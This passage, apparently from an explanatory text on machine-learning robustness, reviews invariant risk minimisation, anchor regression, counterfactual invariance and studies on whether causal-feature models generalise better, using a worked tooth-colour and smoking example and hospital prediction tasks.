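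The guarantee doesn't apply if the populations differ in the mechanism that produces the outcome. If cigarettes were more dangerous in town B, researchers with enough data would usually reject all four sets, so they would at least know that something was wrong.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when biologists had disabled other genes than under normal conditions. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but the procedure would identify it as one only if every other set of genes that passed the test also included it.

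The number of sets to test doubles with each added feature. The lung cancer model with 15 inputs would need 32,768 tests, and the pneumonia records with 46 features would need about 70 trillion. The procedure hardly makes sense for images, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a network to construct stable features for itself. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the last step that turns the features into a prediction, and R^e the average error in population e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for

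min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise R^e(w ∘ Φ) in each population separately

The same last step must be the best possible one in every training population. Tooth colour fails this requirement because the best prediction for a person with stained teeth is 10.4% in town A but 3.6% in town B.

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint is itself a training problem. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

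Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole network and w is a single number, fixed at 1. The slope is zero if scaling all the network's scores slightly up or down would not reduce the error in population e. Otherwise the scores are underconfident or overconfident in that population. A larger λ gives stability more weight relative to accuracy.

In a simple example from the paper, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

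Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the first noise term each have a variance of 10 in one population and 20 in the other, while the second noise term always has a variance of 1. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both populations. The best weight for X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so no single non-zero weight on X₂ brings both slopes to zero. These two weights are close, but the best weight for X₂ would be 0.17 in a population where X₁ and the first noise term each had a variance of 0.1.

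ERM relies mostly on X₂ because X₂ is much closer to Y. Group DRO does no better if its groups are the two populations. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst population's error amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors, and a predictor that minimises any such average still relies mostly on X₂. The Waterbirds groups, by contrast, included birds on the wrong background. Invariant causal prediction doesn't suit this example either, because the noise in Y varies between populations, so the test would reject even the true cause.

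### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green according to its resulting label, but reversed the colour for 20% of digits in the first training population, 10% in the second and 90% in the test population.

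| Model | Accuracy, training populations | Accuracy, test population |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The design depends on the flipped labels, which limit the accuracy of predictions from a digit's shape to 75%, whereas colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in training. Using colour, as ERM does, is therefore the better choice if the new population resembles the old ones. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in the training populations and 50 points higher in the test population. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the relationship between colour and label reverses.

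The success has not always carried over to other versions of the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical penalty failed on variants of Coloured MNIST, most clearly where colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version with two colours per label, on which the original IRM code did no better than ERM. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour would have identified the label in every training population, and IRM could not have detected that it was spurious.

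### Too few populations

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every population and others do not. It assumes unlimited data from each population, so its objections to invariant risk minimization do not depend on small samples.

The difficulty is that two unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Say that X-rays from two hospitals differ in brightness and in the size of a corner marker, each measured on a scale centred on zero:

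| | Brightness, sick patients | Marker size, sick patients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital 2 (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital 3 (new) | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the spread around each average is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum does in both training hospitals. A network that uses the sum therefore meets the IRM requirement, but most of its predictions are wrong at the new hospital. A third training hospital with averages of 2 and 5 would expose the problem, because the sum there would be 7.

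Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training populations than shifting features. Otherwise, its solution relies on shifting features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best stable predictor. Coloured MNIST has only one shifting feature, which may be why two populations were enough. X-rays from different hospitals can differ in dozens of ways, and few studies include that many hospitals.

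For non-linear models, they prove that some predictor nearly satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training populations. In a population that is different enough, however, it acts like ERM. If the relation between the shifting features and the label reverses there, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The objective therefore cannot exclude such a predictor, though training might not find it. The same results apply to several later variants, including one that penalises differences in error between populations.

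### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested how much these methods help when researchers tune them all equally well (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They built DomainBed, software for comparing methods, and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. In each test, they held out one population and trained on the others.

The results depend on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden population, with ERM before the slash and IRM after it. Terra Incognita is the set of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, in which location was a possible shortcut.

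| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Coloured MNIST | Terra Incognita | All seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the training populations | 52.0 / 51.8 | 47.2 / 47.9 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| Each training population in turn, left out of training | 34.2 / 36.3 | 46.2 / 44.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
| The hidden population itself | 58.5 / 70.2 | 52.7 / 50.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the three rules. IRM had a large advantage on Coloured MNIST only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled cases from the hidden population, which a developer usually lacks. Choosing settings by accuracy in the training populations instead favours networks that use colour, because colour predicts the label there. Under the third rule, IRM's higher overall average comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six collections, it averages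 69.0, against 70.7 for ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong performance partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation. Some competing methods may have looked good in earlier papers because they were compared with a weak ERM baseline.

DomainBed is a better test of general robustness than of resistance to shortcuts. In most of its collections, the populations differ in style, such as photographs and cartoons, and the style has little to do with which object is in the picture. Coloured MNIST is the exception, since the relationship between colour and label changes from one population to another. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues extended this objection to many popular benchmarks. They argued that if a spurious correlation does not change enough to hurt ERM, the benchmark cannot show the benefit of removing it. A tie with ERM on such data is therefore only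 weak evidence against these methods.

The methods have not consistently beaten ERM on hospital data either. WILDS, a collection of data sets that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, includes tissue slides from five hospitals, and neither IRM nor group DRO beat ERM at the unseen hospital. In the same year, Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods on chest X-rays and on patient records from several sites. None was consistently better than ERM on the X-rays, though some had limited gains on the records when the researchers deliberately introduced particular shifts. This is roughly what the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues would predict with so few hospitals to learn from.

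### Anchor regression

IRM is designed to remain stable however much the unstable features change, but it can lose accuracy when the changes are small. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a compromise for shifts of limited size.

The method needs an *anchor*, a variable such as region or hospital that affects the data but that nothing else in the model affects. Let r be the error of a prediction and r̄_e the average error in population e. Anchor regression minimises

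average of (r − r̄_e)² + γ × average of r̄_e²

The first part measures how much the errors vary within each population, and the second measures the average error in each population. When γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ forces the average error in each population closer to zero.

The paper's worked example could describe smoking and lung damage in two regions. Cheap tobacco raises smoking by one unit in the first region, and a tax lowers it by one unit in the second. Each unit of smoking adds one unit of damage. Dusty work, which nobody recorded, adds two units of damage, and people who do it smoke one unit more. Ordinary regression gives smoking a weight of 1.67, because smoking is partly a sign of dusty work. The causal weight is 1, and the weight from anchor regression approaches it as γ grows.

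The table gives the mean squared error in a new region where smoking has shifted by a given number of units.

| Method | Weight | No shift | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Causal weight | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

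The causal weight has the same error at every shift size, but for small shifts its error is the highest of the three. Anchor regression has the lowest error for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5 units. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the largest error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data. With γ = 5, that means shifts of up to 2.2 units.

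The guarantee assumes linear relations and covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. Developers also have to guess how large future shifts will be. The causal weight is not always the safer choice. In a similar example where the hidden cause (which would be dusty work here) shifted, it had a larger error than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

### Features that cause the outcome and features that result from it

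Developers sometimes know which attribute should not matter, such as the scanner, and want predictions that don't depend on it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this precisely. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the attribute had been z, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if

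f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A model should give the same score to X-rays of the same chest from different scanners. Ordinary data contain only one version of each case, so nobody can check this invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data, which depend on the direction of causation.

If the outcome causes the features, as when a disease changes an X-ray, predictions must have the same distribution for every scanner among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. If the features cause the outcome, and a common cause links the attribute to the outcome, predictions must have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, with all outcomes pooled. Fairness researchers call the first condition equalised odds and the second demographic parity.

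An example of the second case is a model that predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. The developers do not want the model to depend on whether the review is positive. Imagine that all book reviews on a site are positive, all clothing reviews are negative, and half of each kind are detailed. Book buyers vote more generously:

| | Detailed reviews voted helpful | Brief reviews voted helpful | Share of helpful reviews that are detailed |
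|---|---|---|---|
| Books (positive) | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Clothing (negative) | 60% | 10% | 86% |

A model that looks only at detail ignores sentiment. It gives a high score to half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so it meets the second condition. But it violates the first, because among helpful reviews it gives high scores to 69% of the positive ones and 86% of the negative ones. Training with the first condition would penalise this model for a dependence on sentiment that it does not have. The previous section showed the opposite mistake, where requiring equal predictions at two hospitals ruled out a perfect pneumonia model.

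Veitch and colleagues enforce the appropriate condition by penalizing the distance between the distributions. A predictor can meet the condition without being invariant, but they argue that little better is possible with ordinary data. They also give conditions under which the best invariant predictor in the training population remains the best one elsewhere. The causal relations must stay the same, only the non-causal link between attribute and outcome may change, and the outcome must be equally common in both populations. If the features cause the outcome, further assumptions are needed.

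Blaas and colleagues object that in medicine the outcome is often not equally common across populations, since an older population will have more heart disease. Invariance is also the wrong goal if the attribute itself causes the disease, as a high BMI can by thickening the heart muscle. They also tested a method that makes predictions independent of patient type, using the simulation where a high reading meant illness in one type of patient and health in the other. As the mix of patients changed, the method sometimes did better and sometimes worse than a model that used only the reading. It was not robust, even though the researchers had chosen its settings with knowledge of the new populations. Invariant methods were the better choice when the attribute was only spuriously related to the disease. Blaas and colleagues outline a way to tell the two situations apart, but it requires data from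 the new population.

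## Do models restricted to causes travel better?

The example of discoloured teeth suggests that a model should leave out tooth colour and predict lung cancer only from its causes. In theory this works if the model has all the direct causes and the mechanism stays the same. Real data sets rarely contain every cause, so a developer can't decide from the theory alone whether to follow this advice.

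### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using tabular data mostly about individual people. For each task, they trained models on some populations and tested them on another. The table shows eight of the tasks, with the number of features in each of the three sets Nastl and Hardt compared.

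| Outcome | What differs in the new population | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| High blood pressure | People are overweight or obese | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Patients have Medicare insurance | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
| Sepsis | Length of stay in intensive care | 5 | 39 | 40 |
| High income | People live in New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
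| Unemployment | People have no high-school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Voting for president | People live in the South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Correct answer in an online lesson | School | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, and also consulted an intensive-care practitioner to sort those in the hospital records. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, including those the outcome may also influence. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and whether someone has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes may change their habits and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood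 pressure and heart disease count as effects of diabetes.

The researchers trained about 42,000 models of many types, including decision trees and neural networks, and chose the settings using only the training populations. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the familiar and the new populations, within the margin of error. Between the familiar and new populations, the accuracy of models with only causal features fell significantly more than that of models with all features in seven tasks, and fell less in only one, predicting death in hospital. In that task, the causal model predicted that everyone would survive, which avoided shortcuts but made it useless for finding patients at risk.

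The size of the advantage varied. Nastl and Hardt report each task's accuracies in plots, so the figures here are approximate. For diabetes, accuracy in the new population ranged from about 82.5% to 83.5% across the feature sets, so using every feature added at most about one point. For death in hospital, accuracy ranged from about 87% to 89% in the new population and from 90% to 96% in the familiar one. Most people in these data don't have diabetes and most patients survive, so even a model that always gives the common answer is fairly accurate. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, and reached the same conclusion.

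They also checked whether mistakes in sorting features into causes and non-causes could explain the result, by adding or removing one feature at a time and by testing 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Some sets clearly beat using all the features, but only in the task about online lessons. All of those sets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill surely affects whether a student answers correctly, so the one feature worth dropping was a cause, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

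Some of the helpful features would look like shortcuts in other settings. In the sepsis task, removing the hospital's identity lowered accuracy in the new population. The two populations differed in how long patients stayed in intensive care but presumably came from the same hospitals, so knowing the hospital remained useful. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, by contrast, had to work at a hospital that was not in their training data.

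Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new population in all five. Models that used only these effects did no better in the familiar populations than always predicting the most common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population.

On the eight tasks with enough training populations, invariant risk minimisation and similar automatic methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of features with a stable relation to the outcome, ran on six tasks and rejected every set on four. On the fifth, voting, it found no causes. On the sixth, unemployment, it selected two features, one of which was whether the person had worked in the past week, an effect of unemployment.

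The four rejections suggest that the mechanism differed between populations or that an important cause was missing. But the income data used for this test covered over 120,000 people, so even a difference too small to matter in practice could lead to rejection.

### What the strict list leaves out

The causal models had very little information. In seven of the 16 tasks, they mostly predicted the most common outcome for everyone, and the diabetes model did not include people's weight. Comparing a four-feature model with a 25-feature model tests the value of the 21 extra features as well as the value of causality.

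*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks with five training methods. The table gives average accuracy in the new populations. V-REx penalises differences in error between the training populations.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
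| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Models trained on all features beat those restricted to the strict causal list with all five methods, but beat those restricted to the arguably causal list with only two. For decision trees, the most accurate method, 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained over the strict list came from adding the arguably causal features. Reddy and colleagues used random settings, so differences of a point or less may not be meaningful.

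The results are strong evidence against dropping a feature merely because nobody is sure it is a cause, since many such features probably are causes. They are much weaker evidence about whether to drop features like tooth colour, which almost nobody would list as arguably causal.

Reddy and colleagues also give exact accuracies for tuned neural networks on two health tasks, though not for each set of features. For diabetes, accuracy fell from 87.7% in the familiar populations to 83.2% in the new one, and for hospital readmission it fell from 65.8% to 61.8%. These drops are modest compared with those of the COVID-19 networks, so the tasks may not contain the kind of shift that makes a shortcut dangerous.

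### Spurious relations that stayed the same

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make a similar objection. They examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between populations, for three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, voting and public health insurance. Many non-causal features barely changed, while some of the largest changes were in features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. A model would benefit from keeping features whose relation to the outcome is stable.

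Machlanski and colleagues take the changes in the causal features as a sign of wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. But a real cause's association with the outcome can also differ between populations, as smoking's does in LUCAS, because another cause, recorded or not, is more common in one of them.

They also ran a simulation with the equation

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. In training, s is 1. When s stayed at 1 in the new population, the model with all features did better. When s became −1, which reverses the relation between r and the outcome, the model that used only x did better.

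Suppose that there is one non-causal feature, r, that x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1, and that b is 1. The model with only x has a mean squared error of 2 whether s is 1 or −1. The model with both has an error of 1 when s is 1 and 5 when it is −1. The two models tie when s is 0.5, so in this example dropping r gives a lower error once the relation has lost more than half its strength, even if it hasn't reversed.

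Taken literally, the equation makes r a cause of y, because y is calculated from it. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of dropping an unstable feature, whether or not it is a cause. That fits the online lessons, where the feature worth dropping was a cause. But unstable features are hard to identify in practice, because developers may have a fair idea of which features are causes and no idea which relations will change.

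Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory. In their simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome. They suggest that in typical tables of data, populations may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If each kind has the same outcomes everywhere and the features can tell the kinds apart, the best model for one population is the best for all of them. For example, one clinic might see more patients with stained teeth than another but have the same cancer rate at each tooth colour. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real data sets on which those methods do better.

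They name two promising candidates. One is the pneumonia data, in which asthma predicted survival because patients with asthma received intensive care. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up well if the researchers had first grouped the entries into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one. This is good evidence for choosing stable features, though grouping measurements does not restrict a model to causes.

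### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation for the value of non-causal features, which is that they can carry information about a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the features and the outcome. In the food-stamp data, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If policies differ between states, so will the relation between recorded income and food stamps. A non-causal feature that carries information about the policies lets a model correct for some of the difference.

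Tooth colour can also help identify smokers when records of smoking are wrong. In town A from the previous section, 30% of the 10,000 people smoke, and stained teeth are much more common among smokers. Suppose a fifth of the smokers deny smoking when a clinic asks. Among patients on file as non-smokers, the cancer rate is then 5.4% for those with stained teeth and 1.5% for the rest. A model without tooth colour predicts 2.0% for all of them.

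If both models are used in a town where half the smokers deny smoking, they underestimate the real rates among patients on file as non-smokers, which are 8.3% and 2.1% depending on tooth colour. The model that uses tooth colour is closer. Its typical error (the root mean square of the gap between the predicted risk and the actual rate at each tooth colour) is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the model without it. The model learned to use tooth colour in the first town because smoking was recorded with errors there, and in this case the same information also makes it more robust.

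Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the general point with simulated data. The outcome rose with a feature within every population, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that it fell. Giving the model summary statistics for each population, such as the feature's average, corrected the direction of the relationship. Adding a feature influenced by the hidden confounder improved predictions further.

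Their evidence that this happens in the real data is weaker. They estimate how much the population reveals about the outcome once the features are known, and in seven of eight data sets the estimate is about 2. The true value cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so those estimates must be wrong. Even correct estimates would not show that hidden confounders are responsible, because the relation between features and outcome can also change when the mechanism does. Hidden confounders remain a plausible explanation, since social and medical data nearly always omit important causes.

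### When to drop the teeth

Tooth colour helped in the last example because only the honesty of smokers changed. If staining changes, whether tooth colour still helps depends on how much staining changes and how well the clinic records smoking. The table shows models trained in the first town and applied in a town where fluoride stains some share of everyone's teeth, on top of the usual stains. Smoking and the share of smokers who deny it stay the same. Each cell gives the typical error, in percentage points, among patients recorded as non-smokers. The number before the slash is for the model with tooth colour, and the number after it is for the model without.

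| Share of people with fluoride stains | A fifth of smokers deny it | Half of smokers deny it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 1.4 | 0 / 2.4 |
| 15% | 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.4 / 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.2 / 0.5 | 3.3 / 1.0 |

Without fluoride, dropping tooth colour always makes the model's predictions worse. If half the smokers deny smoking, for example, the model without tooth colour predicts a 3.3% risk for people with stained teeth, whose actual risk is 8.3%.

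When fluoride has stained the teeth of half the population, dropping tooth colour from the model clearly helps. If a fifth of smokers deny smoking, the model with tooth colour predicts 283 cancers among patients recorded as non-smokers, but only 154 occur. The model without tooth colour predicts the correct total.

In the middle row, the same shift in staining makes tooth colour slightly harmful where smoking records are fairly good but still useful where they are poor. If smoking were recorded accurately, a model could drop tooth colour without predicting any worse. When a clinic can improve its smoking records, doing so is therefore safer than either keeping or dropping tooth colour.

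### A local model or a steadier one

A hospital that wants a model for its own patients can use every predictor that works there, monitor the model's accuracy and retrain it when accuracy drops. Or it can give up some accuracy for a model in which the relations between predictors and outcome are more likely to last.

The case for the local model is that a hospital only needs predictions for its own patients. If the relation between features and outcome differs from place to place, a single set of weights will work well in few places. Reddy and colleagues similarly argue from theory for learning what is specific to each population rather than relying only on what all populations share.

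Some evidence from practice supports this. In 2022, Jenny Yang and colleagues compared three ways for English hospital trusts to adopt a COVID-19 screening model built elsewhere: using it unchanged, adjusting only the alert threshold, or continuing to train it on local patients. Continued training worked best. Epic's sepsis model also did better once each health system trained it on its own patients, though Epic made other changes at the same time that may explain part of the improvement.

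Many hospitals don't have enough recent cases to retrain a model. With 20 cases of a disease a year, chance alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by about 44% in either direction, and the effects of dozens of features are even harder to estimate. A smaller correction may be enough. If smoking becomes rarer, the tooth-colour model still ranks patients correctly, and the hospital only has to lower the predicted risks. Davis and colleagues found in 2017 that models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals needed this kind of correction. Over the years, the models continued to rank patients well but increasingly overestimated their risk. With fluoride, the model would need a new weight on tooth colour, which takes more data to estimate.

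Retraining can also repeat the mistake about asthma if doctors treat patients in response to the model's alerts. A model limited to well-understood features has the same problem, but its developers are more likely to notice an implausible weight.

How long a bad model would go unnoticed matters as much as how bad it would be. In the town where a fifth of smokers deny smoking, the model with tooth colour has a mean squared error of 0 before the fluoride arrives and 5.0 after half the people have fluoride stains. The model without tooth colour has errors of 1.9 and 0.2. Averaged over time, the model with tooth colour has the lower error as long as somebody corrects it before the period with the new stains reaches about 28% of its total time in use.

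For sepsis, a hospital learns within days whether a warning was right, so it could catch such a failure early and can reasonably use a model tuned to local habits. Lung cancer may take decades to appear, but the hospital could monitor the model's inputs instead of waiting for outcomes. In this example, the share of recorded non-smokers with stained teeth would jump from 14% to 57%. That would be a clear warning that something had changed, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. More smokers might be lying, in which case the model should keep using tooth colour, or the town might have a new well. Someone would have to find out about the water to tell which explanation was right.
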